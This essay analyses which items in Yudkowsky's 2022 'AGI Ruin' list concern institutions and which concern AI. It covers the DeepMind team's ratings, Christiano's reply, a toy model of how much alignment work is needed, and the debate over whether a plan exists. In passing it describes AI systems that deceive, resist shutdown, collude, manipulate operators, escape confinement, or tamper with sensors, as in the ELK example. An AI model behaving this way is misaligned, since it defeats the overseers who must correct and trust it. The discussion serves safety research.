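# Claims about institutions and society in lists of reasons why advanced AI could be lethal

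## Which items on the lists are about people and not about AI systems?

A number of researchers and writers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone on Earth, and some have listed their reasons. Some of these reasons are about AI systems, including how training shapes them, what very capable ones could do, and why their builders might lose control of them. The others are claims about people and institutions: that nobody has a plan, that the researchers working on the danger cannot tell good work from bad, that many companies and governments will soon be able to build the same lethal system, and that time is short. It is fair to ask why these claims belong in an argument about how hard a technical problem is.

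The best known of the lists is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which he posted on 5 June 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and by his own count had then spent twenty-one years on the problem. At the start of the copy on MIRI's website, he explains that he had tried several times to write an organized account and failed because different readers wanted different points first. He gave up and published 43 numbered "rants" instead.

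A few terms recur in the 2022 list and in the replies to it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend, at minimum without killing or disempowering people, though Yudkowsky asks for little more than that some people survive. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants, and it can stop matching what one wants when a person or training process pursues it hard. The plain-language *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* gives the example of a cleaning robot asked to make sure that it sees no mess, which it can do by closing its eye.

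The "first critical try" is the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone. Nobody can correct a failure on that try. A "pivotal act" is a single large action, done with AGI, that stops anyone else from building a lethal AGI. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He chose it as a mild overestimate of how much power such an act would take, and he does not advocate it.

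### Section C, and one item outside it

The 43 items fall into three sections. Section A (#1 to #9) sets up the problem. Section B (#10 to #36) covers the jump from safe training conditions to dangerous ones, the difficulty of giving a system the intended goals, the opacity of neural networks, and a few schemes that Yudkowsky thinks won't work, such as playing several AIs off against one another. Section C (#37 to #43) is about people. Yudkowsky partly marks this division himself when his first line sends impatient readers to Section B for the "technical difficulties of alignment proper". He opens Section C by imagining a reader who grants that the problems are significant but assumes that a whole field of AI safety, and many worried organizations, must be making progress on them, and he uses the seven items to answer that reader.

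In #37, Yudkowsky describes a familiar pattern in which young scientists take up a hard problem optimistically, meet repeated setbacks, and become cynical veterans who warn newcomers. His example is the 1956 Dartmouth project, whose organizers hoped to make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer. He argues that the first major failure with AGI will kill everyone, so nobody will live to become a veteran and people should adopt the veteran's pessimism now. In #38, he argues that most AI safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, treating published papers as a proxy for progress. He says the field is making no real progress and has no "recognition function" for identifying real progress if it came, so a billion extra dollars would buy mostly noise.

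Items #39 to #41 are about talent. In #39, Yudkowsky writes that he worked out the difficulties unprompted and has little hope of real alignment work from people who waited for someone else's argument. He does not know how to teach people to notice the difficulties on their own. In #40, he doubts that anyone could get great work by paying $5 million apiece to proven geniuses from other fields. Such people made their names in fields with tight feedback loops, where it is soon clear whether a piece of work succeeded, and neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He would have somewhat more hope in a credible promise to pay well for good work after the fact. In #41, he writes that reading the list cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, but that the ability to write it unprompted would. He takes the fact that he still had to write it himself as a sign that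 only one person can.

Yudkowsky begins #42 with "There's no plan." He claims that worlds that survive had a written, public plan decades before this point. In our world, he says, every candidate plan has holes that he can point out at once, and most organizations do not notice that they need a plan. In #43 he describes a surviving world more broadly. Key people there take responsibility for finding the flaws in their own plans, the work started earlier, and half of those who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead. He adds that a lot of those better worlds die anyway because the problem is hard.

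One item in Section A belongs with these seven. In #4, Yudkowsky argues that humanity cannot just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor gains the capability to destroy the world, five others will have it. This proliferation puts a time limit on solving alignment. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the limit, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. He also complains that some large actors, such as Facebook AI Research, are led by people who disdain talk of AGI safety. Very little in #4 depends on how an AI system behaves, apart from the assumption that a misaligned AGI would be lethal.

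### Items that join the two kinds of claim

The items near #4 are harder to classify because Yudkowsky ties a claim about AI to a claim about somebody else who is building it. The clearest example is #5, where he grants that a very weak AI system is safe in the way that a sponge is safe, but argues that building a sponge does not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later, when it catches up with the leader. This argument joins a claim about AI, that a system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to do much, to a claim about what Facebook would do once it caught up.

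Rivals are also the only reason for the pivotal act in #6. If nobody else were going to build an unaligned AGI, the act would have nothing to prevent, and a laboratory could stop at a modest, well-behaved system. In #7 Yudkowsky argues that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe, partly because of what he thinks powerful systems are like, and partly because whoever attempts the act faces other actors at roughly the same level who do not want anyone to stop them.

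Item #3, on the first critical try, is also partly about people, though less obviously. Yudkowsky's claim that an error with a lethal system is final seems to be only about AI, but nobody would have to make the try if everybody could stay with weak systems. He rules this out in his heading to Section A, where he sees no option of "everyone" retreating to safe, weak problems. In #3 he also claims that research has no authority to say which things people must get right, and that a scientific education leaves most people unprepared for puzzles of that kind.

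An item is mixed in the table if part of Yudkowsky's argument in that item depends on what people or organizations do. By this rule, 28 items are technical, 8 are institutional and 7 are mixed.

| Items | Kind | Subject, or reason for calling the item mixed |
|---|---|---|
| #1, #2 | Technical | AI can learn faster and go further than people, and could overpower them |
| #3 | Mixed | AI: an error with a lethal system is final. People: no authority can say what researchers must get right, and their education has not prepared them |
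| #4 | Institutional | Proliferation and the time limit that comes with it |
| #5 | Mixed | AI: a system weak enough to be safe does little. People: someone else will build a stronger one |
| #6 | Mixed | AI: only a powerful system could carry out a pivotal act. People: rival builders make the act necessary |
| #7 | Mixed | AI: no safely weak system has enough power for a pivotal act. People: the act must overcome capable opponents |
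| #8 to #10 | Technical | Skills spread to unwanted tasks; useful AGI is dangerous to run; nobody can safely train on lethal behaviour |
| #11 | Mixed | AI: abilities and alignment must carry over from cheap, safe training to tasks the system never practised. People: the next project is two years behind, and others would notice failed attempts |
| #12 to #23 | Technical | Problems that first appear at high capability; goals that differ from the training target; flawed human feedback; resistance to shutdown |
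| #24 | Mixed | AI: the two main routes to alignment both fail, for different reasons. People: those who blur the two misjudge the difficulty |
| #25 | Technical | The opacity of neural networks |
| #26 | Mixed | AI: seeing that a system plans to kill does not give anyone a safe one. People: if one laboratory refuses to run it, another destroys the world later |
| #27 to #36 | Technical | Hidden deception; outputs that people cannot check; alien ways of thinking; collusion between AIs; failure of confinement |
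| #37 to #43 | Institutional | The alignment field, its talent, and the absence of a plan |

Someone else could reasonably classify a few of these items differently. Items #20 and #36 are about people, since #20 concerns the systematic errors of human raters and #36 concerns how easily an AI could manipulate its operators. But these are facts about human minds and don't involve any company's policy or government's conduct. In #9 and #30, Yudkowsky takes the need for a pivotal act from #6 without repeating the reason for it, so both items depend indirectly on the claim about rivals. In #17, #19 and #25, he reports what nobody knew how to do in 2022, which is a fact about a field as well as about neural networks. In #23, which concerns corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, he mentions that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an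 agent that would allow its own shutdown. He uses this institutional history as evidence for a mathematical claim, so #23 stays in the technical row, though it doesn't fit there neatly.

The *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, which was meant only to tidy up the original, divides the items differently. It puts the complaints about researchers, #37 to #43, under a separate heading, "The AI safety field", but includes the single chance of #3 and the time limit of #4 under "Why AI alignment is hard".

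### How DeepMind's alignment team rated the list

In 2022 some members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviewed all 43 items on that year's list. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives eight people's anonymous answers, on a scale from agree to disagree, with comments. All eight had read the list at some point, though some rated the items from summaries of a sentence or two. The published tables sort each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers cannot track respondents across items to see whether the same people rejected both the institutional and the technical claims.

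The respondents agreed most on items #1, #2, #8, #14, #16, #18, #23, #28 and #36, which are all in technical rows of the table. They disagreed most with #6, #24, #39 and #42, which all involve people. On #6, they accepted that the period of acute danger has to end, but not that a small number of actors must end it by one discrete, unilateral act. On #24, they did not think the alignment community was confusing the two routes very much. On #39, most saw no need for a researcher to generate all the arguments alone. On #42, they thought a world could survive without the kind of plan they took Yudkowsky to have in mind.

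Another sixteen items split the team. In Section C these were #38, on the field's lack of progress, #41, on having to be able to write the list, and #43, which the summary shortened to a statement that too few people have noticed or understood the risks. In Section A they were #4, #5, #7 and #9. The other nine came from Section B, so the team was also divided over many purely technical matters. Neither #37 nor #40 was in any of the three groups. One respondent mostly disagreed with #37 because humanity seems rather risk-averse, judging by drug regulators and helicopter parents, and another responded to #40 by asking what anyone had tried.

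The institutional claims were therefore the less popular part of the list, at least with these eight respondents, but it is unclear how much to read into that. The four most disputed items all fit the pattern only if #24 counts as mixed, which is a judgement call. The respondents also belong to the field that Yudkowsky disparages in #38 to #41, and two of them declined to evaluate #38 because the answer depends on how the field is defined. The wording of the summaries may also have affected the answers. A person could agree that too few people understand the risks and still reject Yudkowsky's portrait of a surviving world, but the form had one box for both.

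The authors regretted a related flaw in the design. People often agreed with an item as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and many such answers ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". They wrote that it would have been better to collect two scores, one for whether the statement is true and one for what it implies about risk. For example, all four comments on #26 are versions of "mostly agree", yet one respondent thought that proof of a prototype's murderous plans would massively change humanity's position. The two scores could differ completely for #42, since one can accept that no plan exists and deny that anybody needs one. In a later note, the person who ran the survey guessed that its results still held roughly for the team, but had not repeated it and still hoped that somebody would try the version with separate ratings.

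### Two other lists, and a later reading

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, answered Yudkowsky the same month. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements. About half of the agreements are about people. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone accepted that the risk was real. He says many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties because people gravitate to the most tractable research. He considers not building powerful AI a hard policy problem, since it needs geopolitical coordination of a kind that has often failed when the stakes were clearer. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would rise to a novel challenge at 50-50, and he lowered them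 because of COVID. He also thinks no current plan for aligning AI is especially likely to work without a lot of iteration.

This is compatible with the DeepMind results because Christiano's claims are weaker than Yudkowsky's. Christiano writes that many projects miss the point, while Yudkowsky writes that the field has no way to recognize progress. Christiano finds no plan with a high probability of success, while Yudkowsky finds none without immediately obvious flaws. Like the DeepMind team, Christiano objects to the stronger versions. He does not believe that surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, or that the ability to write the list shows who can contribute. He also doesn't consider MIRI's failure in #23 evidence of much, since he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. Christiano also distinguishes institutional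 problems from scientific ones. He writes that the fact that reality will not force anyone to solve alignment before building AGI makes "the institutional problem vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

Christiano also counted about twenty technical difficulties in Yudkowsky's list. The table has 28, but Yudkowsky introduces some items as more general versions of their neighbours. Christiano said that a report from his own organization, ARC, already contained at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, and that about half of those overlapped with Yudkowsky's. That report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is about a single open problem. Suppose that engineers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and then search for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions would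 tamper with the cameras, so that the pictures show happy people whatever is really happening. The model has the information that someone tampered with the cameras, and the problem is how to train it to report this. ARC summarizes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

All ten difficulties that Christiano lists from the report are technical. For instance, a system that learns from human judgements will also learn human errors, and some bad actions have no consequences that a human could recognize for many years. He adds that a competitive world would push people into a bad outcome if they failed to build an AI that understands such actions, which is the only hint of rival actors in the ten. None of them corresponds to #37 to #43. This shows that a list of difficulties can omit the institutional items, though the comparison is not quite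 fair to Yudkowsky. The ARC researchers were describing a research problem that they hoped to hire people to work on, whereas he was explaining why he expects everyone to die, and whether anybody competent is working on the problem matters a good deal to that explanation.

A retrospective posted on 19 April 2026 on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, reviewed the 2022 list in light of four more years of AI progress. Nearly every item in Sections A and B got a tick, an objection or at least a comment, but Section C got no grades. The author, who is not an alignment researcher, took #37 to #43 to be about the incompetence of other safety researchers and the impossibility of replacing Yudkowsky. The author found these items less interesting than the claims about AI, lacked the experience in the field to dispute them, and included someone else's reply for balance. Of the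 eight institutional items, only #4 received a verdict, which was "probably wrong".

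## Can a fact about institutions support the claim that alignment is hard?

When people say that alignment is hard, they may mean that nobody could ever do it, that it would take an enormous amount of work, or that nobody will finish the work before someone builds a lethal system. A fact about institutions can support the third claim, but not the first two. For example, incompetent leadership at every AI company could easily be why nobody solved alignment in time, but it would not make the problem insoluble or increase the work a solution requires.

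The case that alignment is impossible comes mostly from theoretical computer science. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gathers several such results. One shows that, for AI architectures able to run any program, no general procedure can decide whether a system has a given alignment property on all possible inputs. That theorem holds in any society, however responsible its companies and however good its research. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results and that people may well solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. The results rule out a general guarantee of alignment, but a system without that guarantee won't necessarily kill anyone.

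*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a game in which capable agents try to reach agreement. They can agree with a probability arbitrarily close to 1, but the amount of communication they need can grow exponentially with the number of tasks and agents.

Someone can think that alignment needs only a modest amount of work and still fear that the work will come too late. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, drew a scale of difficulty that includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, the most famous open question in theoretical computer science. Evan Hubinger, an alignment team lead at the same company, uses this scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If people only had to train away misbehaviour that they can easily detect, he would put alignment at the steam-engine level or below. He thinks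 the Apollo level is still very possible, because the models of late 2025 had not yet posed the harder problems, such as overseeing a system whose work people cannot check. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. He also says that people could fail even at a steam-engine problem, though he doesn't expect them to, and that a laboratory in a race might not have time for the hard parts.

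### What Yudkowsky says he is claiming

Yudkowsky says which of these he means in the preamble to his 2022 list. In the copy on MIRI's website, the preamble contains three notes, numbered negatively to separate them from the 43 items, and two of these notes define the claim.

In note -2 he sets a low target. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for provable safety, or for a system that shares human values exactly. He says practically all of the difficulty is in getting the risk below near-certainty that everyone dies, and that people could then probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. He thinks even the low target is too much to ask "in practice, using the techniques we actually have".

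In note -1 he says that none of this is about impossibility in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example for readers who know machine learning is the activation function, the small calculation that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. Most networks once used the sigmoid, a complicated function that passes training signals badly through many layers. The field took decades to find ReLU, which works much better and is just the larger of the input and zero.

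Yudkowsky also says in note -1 that ordinary human science could solve every problem on the list, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. The list is about problems that people are "not on course to solve in practice in time" on the first critical try. Whether they are on course depends on how many of them are working, what they are working on and how long they have. Items such as #4, on the time limit, and #38, on the unproductive field, are therefore ordinary premises of his argument. They would not help to show that alignment is impossible or that it takes a great deal of work. If anything, the figure of a hundred years suggests an upper limit on how much work he has in mind.

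The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the list similarly. In *On AGI Ruin*, he summarizes part of it as the claim that people get only one chance to solve the problem and don't have much time.

Nate Soares, who directed MIRI at the time, went further in mid-2022. Many people believed he was pessimistic because he thought alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, which he called "flatly false". He saw mastering alignment as a normal scientific problem, roughly like ones humanity has solved before. He thought it was trickier because people probably have to master it before they have spent much time working with general intelligences, but he wrote that this alone would not undermine his hope. He was pessimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. Yudkowsky writes in #3 that practically all of the real lethality comes from the first critical try. So two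 colleagues at MIRI were both very pessimistic but emphasized different premises, and the one that mattered most to Soares was institutional.

Greenblatt's later estimates of the risk of an AI takeover also depend heavily on institutions. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five scenarios with decreasing political will and support from AI companies. The estimated risk is 7% in the best scenario and 75% in the worst, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent it. These are one researcher's judgements, but they imply that the behaviour of governments and companies can change the risk about tenfold.

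### A simple model

A small model can show how an institutional premise does its work. Let W be the work needed, in researcher-years of useful effort. Let E be the number of researchers, f the share of their effort that helps, and T the years left before someone builds a lethal system. The researchers succeed if

W ≤ f × E × T

Nobody knows how large W is. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a way to handle this in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He treats a problem as completely unsolved until the resources spent on it reach some threshold, and completely solved after that. Since he doesn't know where the threshold is, he spreads his guess over several orders of magnitude. The sudden jump is a simplification, but it fits Yudkowsky's note -2, in which nearly all of the work goes into getting from certain death to some chance of survival.

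The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose W has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 3,000 researcher-years and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Then there is about a two-in-three chance that W lies between 300 and 30,000.

| Researchers (E) | Useful share (f) | Years left (T) | Useful researcher-years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
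| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 500 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 2,500 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 30 | 3,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 30 | 75,000 | 92% |

The technical problem is the same in every row. Reducing the share of wasted effort from nine tenths to half helps almost as much as giving the field 25 extra years. Yudkowsky says in #4 that powerful actors who hold back together only delay the time limit, but in this example a delay from 5 years to 30 is worth 28 percentage points. T is also uncertain. A technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) points out that if the deadline comes early, less total work gets done, so an extra unit of work is worth more.

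The percentages depend heavily on how widely one spreads the guess about W. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for not knowing the order of magnitude is that no tenfold range should have more than 30% of the probability. The example gives 38% to the tenfold range around the median, so it is a little overconfident by that test. A standard deviation of a factor of twenty would pass, and would change the 22% to 27% and the 92% to 86%.

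W could also be infinite. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty of building safe advanced systems "could lie anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible", and recommends that a centralised project invest heavily in finding out how difficult it is. The bell curve excludes the possibility that it is impossible, so someone who gives that a 10% chance would need to multiply every percentage in the table by 0.9.

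The shape of the curve could matter more than its width. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) raises this possibility for a different goal, a flourishing future for humanity. A middling probability of success may combine some belief that the goal is almost impossible with some belief that it is very easy, in which case effort makes less difference than one would think. If alignment were like this, with even odds that W is 100 researcher-years or ten million, every row of the table would show 50%. Facts about institutions would then hardly matter, even to whether the solution comes in time. They matter to the extent that W could plausibly lie between the amount of work the present field will do and the amount a better one would do.

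### What the model leaves out

The formula treats thirty years of work by a thousand people as equal to one year of work by thirty thousand, which ignores the fact that some experiments cannot start until others have finished. If any part of alignment takes fifteen years of sequential steps, adding researchers will not get it done in five.

In the model, E and f can also vary separately. Yudkowsky's remark in #38 that a billion extra dollars would buy mostly noise implies that f would fall as E rose. If the field grew to five times its size and the average usefulness of its work fell to a fifth, the total amount of useful work would not change.

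AI agents that do alignment research could raise E enormously, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to doubt their f. Nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, so researchers must study proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal about alignment. The paper argues that automating this work could lead researchers to believe that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

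The model's most serious omission is the first critical try. It treats researchers as having succeeded once they have done enough work, but in Yudkowsky's account they must still apply the results correctly to a kind of system that nobody has run, and they may not know whether they have done enough. Accounting for this means multiplying every percentage in the table by the chance that they get it right. If that chance is one half, even the 92% falls to 46%. Yudkowsky writes in #4 that a time limit would be a terrifying challenge by historical standards even with unlimited safe retries, and so would a single try even with unlimited time.

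The size of that chance depends on what people can learn beforehand. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of switching between saying that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and saying that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Christiano agrees that there is only one critical try, but he expects people to learn a lot in advance from toy models of alignment failure and ordinary trial and error. Yudkowsky grants in #3 that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but in #12 and #13 he doubts whether problems that matter at high levels of intelligence will show up in those systems at all, which is a question about AI rather than institutions.

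### Counting the same failure twice

If alignment research is making slow progress, W may be large or f may be small. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of this ambiguity, in which a person pays to think up approaches to a problem and divides effort among them. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a valid one produces a breakthrough sooner if the problem is easy. When no breakthrough comes, the person can't tell a bad approach from a hard problem. Wu finds that the best strategy includes returning to abandoned approaches, which would never make sense if the person knew the difficulty from the start.

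Evidence for one of the two explanations of slow progress weakens the case for the other. Suppose that W is equally likely to be small or large, that the field is equally likely to be effective or wasteful, that the two are independent, and that progress is quick only when W is small and the field is effective. Someone who sees slow progress should then raise the probability that W is large from one half to two thirds. If they later learn that the field is wasteful, they should lower it back to one half, because a wasteful field would have made slow progress whether W was small or large. In general, slow progress by a less effective field is weaker evidence that the problem is hard.

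It is therefore a mistake to use the slow progress both to set f at 0.1 and to raise the estimate of W. With 1,000 researchers and five years, raising the median of W from 3,000 to 30,000 cuts the chance of success from 22% to about 4%, and the entire drop comes from counting the same evidence twice.

An honest update would be much smaller. Suppose the same invented curve covered all the work needed since the field began, and researchers had spent 2,000 researcher-years without success. Global Priorities Project's method is to cut off the part of the curve below the useful effort so far and rescale the rest. The median would then rise from 3,000 to about 7,700 if half of the effort was useful, to about 4,200 if a tenth was, and to only about 3,100 if a hundredth was. Failure alone would raise the median to 30,000 only after about 9,000 researcher-years of useful work, which means 90,000 in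 total if a tenth of all the work was useful. The real field was tiny by comparison. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of alignment researchers in the world at about 300. The method also assumes that people would recognize a solution if they had one, which Yudkowsky says this field could not do.

Christiano makes the same complaint without the arithmetic. He thinks Yudkowsky's confidence comes largely from his own experience of working on alignment, although society has spent very little total effort on it. He concludes that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is". He adds that it may well be very hard, and that people may well fail to solve it even if it is easy.

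Yudkowsky could answer that MIRI, unlike the rest of the field, was working on the right problems, so its failure to solve the shutdown problem in #23 should count for more. This would strengthen his case only slightly, because MIRI was small. If it had put in 150 researcher-years (again an invented figure), all of them useful, its failure would raise the median from 3,000 to about 4,000.

Yudkowsky has a better answer in the technical items. In #21, for example, he argues that reality corrects an AI system's false beliefs but not its misdirected goals. This reason to expect a large W doesn't depend on how well anyone has done at alignment research. If arguments like that are sound, he can combine a large W with a small f without counting anything twice. In #38 he also suggests that the difficulty partly explains the state of the field. The real problems are out of reach, he says, so the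 field has selected for people willing to work in it anyway. In that case W and f are not independent, and a wasteful field is some evidence of a hard problem. That evidence is weak, though, if the ordinary pressures of funding and publication could produce the same field around an easier problem.

It matters which explanation is right, because reform would raise the chance of success more under one than the other. If the median of W stays at 3,000 and f is lowered to 0.01, the chance is also 4%. This case is closer to what Soares described, and if the field then raised f to 0.5, the chance would rise to 47%. With a median of 30,000 and f at 0.1, raising f to 0.5 would lift the chance only from 4% to 14%.

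### Does Yudkowsky change the claim partway through?

Critics have accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment is hard with the claim that it is impossible within the time limit. Christiano says that Yudkowsky generalizes from pessimism about solving problems easily to pessimism about solving them at all, so that if a technique doesn't solve a problem immediately, he concludes that research on it won't help much. Christiano replies that future researchers can choose the details of what they try, so anyone who predicts that they will fail has to address the strongest existing proposals and ask whether the objections will still be hard to overcome once people know more. In the model, an objection to today's methods suggests that some work remains, but it doesn't show that the remaining work exceeds f × E × T.

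The April 2026 retrospective, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, makes a related complaint that the list's argument depends mostly on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution". The leading laboratories plan to improve their safety methods a little with each new model. Whether this can work depends, among other things, on how powerful a system people can build before they lose control of it, and the author finds no easy answer to that in the list. Without an answer, nobody can say how much of the work has to be done by when.

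Some of Yudkowsky's wording supports the charge. In #24 he calls the two main approaches to alignment "unsolvable" and one of them "lethally unworkable". In #22 he denies that alignment has a simple core like the one he thinks general intelligence has, which is in tension with a textbook full of simple ideas that work. He could reconcile the two by arguing that a simple method might produce a complicated set of goals, but he doesn't do so there.

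The best defence is that, before the first item, Yudkowsky stated which claim he was making. At the end of note -1, he denies that he means anything much stronger about impossibility in principle. A reader who remembers this can take "unsolvable" in #24 to mean unsolvable on the first try with anything like the present methods. Yudkowsky repeats part of the qualification in that item, where he says human values are far out of reach for "our FIRST TRY at AGI".

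He also doesn't need to separate W from f to argue that people are running late. If researchers had covered a hundredth of the distance in five years and had five years left, they would be badly behind, whether the distance was long or they were slow. He could cite the slow progress once, as evidence that they are behind, without double-counting it. But this argument assumes that the pace will stay the same, and how much a better field could raise it depends on whether f was low to begin with.

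## Is it true that nobody has a plan, and is a plan needed?

Item #42 claims that in 2022 nobody had an adequate plan for surviving AGI, and that worlds that survive do have one. Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on both claims. Our lack of a plan matters little if surviving worlds mostly get by without one, and if they do have plans, it matters whether ours are as bad as he says.

A company cannot refute Yudkowsky's claim that nobody has a plan just by publishing something it calls a plan. In the original wording, which MIRI hosts, he complains that few organizations even see the advantage of a "pretend plan". Such a plan would fool those effective altruists (members of a charitable movement that funds much AI safety work) who are too modest to trust their own judgement about its holes. Ruling out pretend plans is a fair precaution, but it makes his claim hard to test, because the only test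 he offers in #42 is whether he can immediately point to a plan's holes.

In a later revision of the list, also on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky leaves out "There's no plan" and the remarks about himself. He still says that the worlds that survive have plans, and he adds that nobody who says they want to build AGI works as hard at finding out what might go wrong as engineers do when they double-check an ordinary bridge. This comparison with engineers is a better claim than the original because other people could check it without asking him.

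### Do surviving worlds have plans?

Under Christiano's 2022 reply, a commenter disputed his denial that surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, and asked what plan he believed we had. Christiano said nobody knew whether the obvious ideas would work with effort, and he knew of no plan that was acceptably likely to work and also held up under mildly pessimistic assumptions. The commenter suggested that the plan was to fix the holes and not deploy powerful AGI until then. Christiano wouldn't call that a plan either, but said many people hoped for it and had thought a bit about how to delay deployment by six months to two years if things looked risky.

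Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly agreed that nobody has a plan, but they disagreed about whether one is needed. Christiano thought that most worlds lack the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants, whether or not they survive. He guessed that if alignment is hard, what people end up doing won't follow any existing plan very closely, even in much better worlds that have plenty of plans.

He conceded that the best worlds have many very good plans and extensive analysis of how they would play out. But he added that he would give the best possible world a very low probability of doom even if alignment were impossible in principle. Presumably people in such a world would notice that alignment was impossible and not build the AI. In that case, the world is saved because the people in charge are careful and can act together, and its plans are a result of those same traits.

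Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tenth of all worlds in our position survive and a tenth have a good plan. If 95% of the survivors have a plan, a world without one has about a 1 in 180 chance of surviving. If only half of them do, the chance is about 1 in 18. Accepting Yudkowsky's claim about surviving worlds, rather than assuming that only half had a plan, therefore lowers the estimated chance of surviving without one by a factor of ten. But even the lower figure wouldn't show that writing a plan helps, since a careless world that copied a careful world's plan would still be careless. In #43, Yudkowsky himself lists the plan alongside an early start, more talented researchers and leaders who look for flaws in their own proposals. He may well be right that these go together. If so, the lack of a plan is a bad sign, but writing one might not change much.

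Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, thought the argument was mostly about how much detail a plan needs to count as one, and less about whether plans have holes. If someone's plan is to keep doing alignment research until the problem is solved, whether it has a hole depends on how hard alignment is, which the parties already disagree about. Ngo also took Yudkowsky to believe that detailed plans are very useful for making progress, and he was not convinced. He said the Wright brothers' plan for solving flight worked even though it would not have met Yudkowsky's standard.

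Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky does not believe this about plans in general. Trial and error usually works very well, the commenter said, but on Yudkowsky's view it will not work for alignment because people have to get it right the first time, so detailed plans are the only hope.

This answer seems right about the most important difference between the two cases, which is that nobody could carry on after a failed first critical try with advanced AI. The Wrights could work by trial and error because their failures were small. They flew kites and gliders before they fitted an engine. When they found errors in the published aerodynamic tables, they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. A crash could have killed one of them, as one killed the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal in 1896, but others would have carried on, as the Wrights did after Lilienthal.

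Ngo's example is still of some use. The Wrights learned much of what they needed to know from tests that were cheaper and safer than powered flight. They had no detailed plan for an aeroplane, but they worked in an order that kept most failures survivable, and an AGI developer could want to do the same.

There is also a reason to expect any early technical plan to be wrong. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* contrasts a student who wants to become a doctor, and can follow a plan as a list of steps, with someone who wanted to build a solid-state electronic amplifier in 1940. Nobody had built such a device, the existing theories didn't work, and the first concrete plans failed. Bell Labs had a working transistor in 1947. If alignment is like this, any plan for it will normally have visible holes. Yudkowsky could accept that and reply that the transistor's inventors could fail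 and try again, unlike people trying to align a dangerously powerful AI.

Whether a plan is needed therefore depends on how much people can learn before the first critical try, which is not one of the two premises in #42. Christiano is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky. If failures in weaker systems are informative, people can solve most problems by trial and error, and they mainly need a plan for when to stop. If many of the important problems won't show up in weaker systems, people need a detailed plan in advance, but that plan is very hard to write because it would have to cover problems nobody has yet observed. Yudkowsky's answer is that surviving worlds started decades ago, which may be true but offers little guidance to anyone starting now.

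### What the companies have written down

A plan can be useful even if its technical part turns out to be wrong, as long as it covers what to do in that case. This suggests five standards that are easier to check than the absence of gaping holes: the plan is written, is public, covers what happens if alignment fails, estimates the risk that remains if people follow it, and binds whoever wrote it. The first two come from Yudkowsky. Meeting all five would be strong evidence that a plan is real, though not that it is good.

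The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas. They used absolute standards, weighted the evidence as they saw fit, and gave written reasons. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

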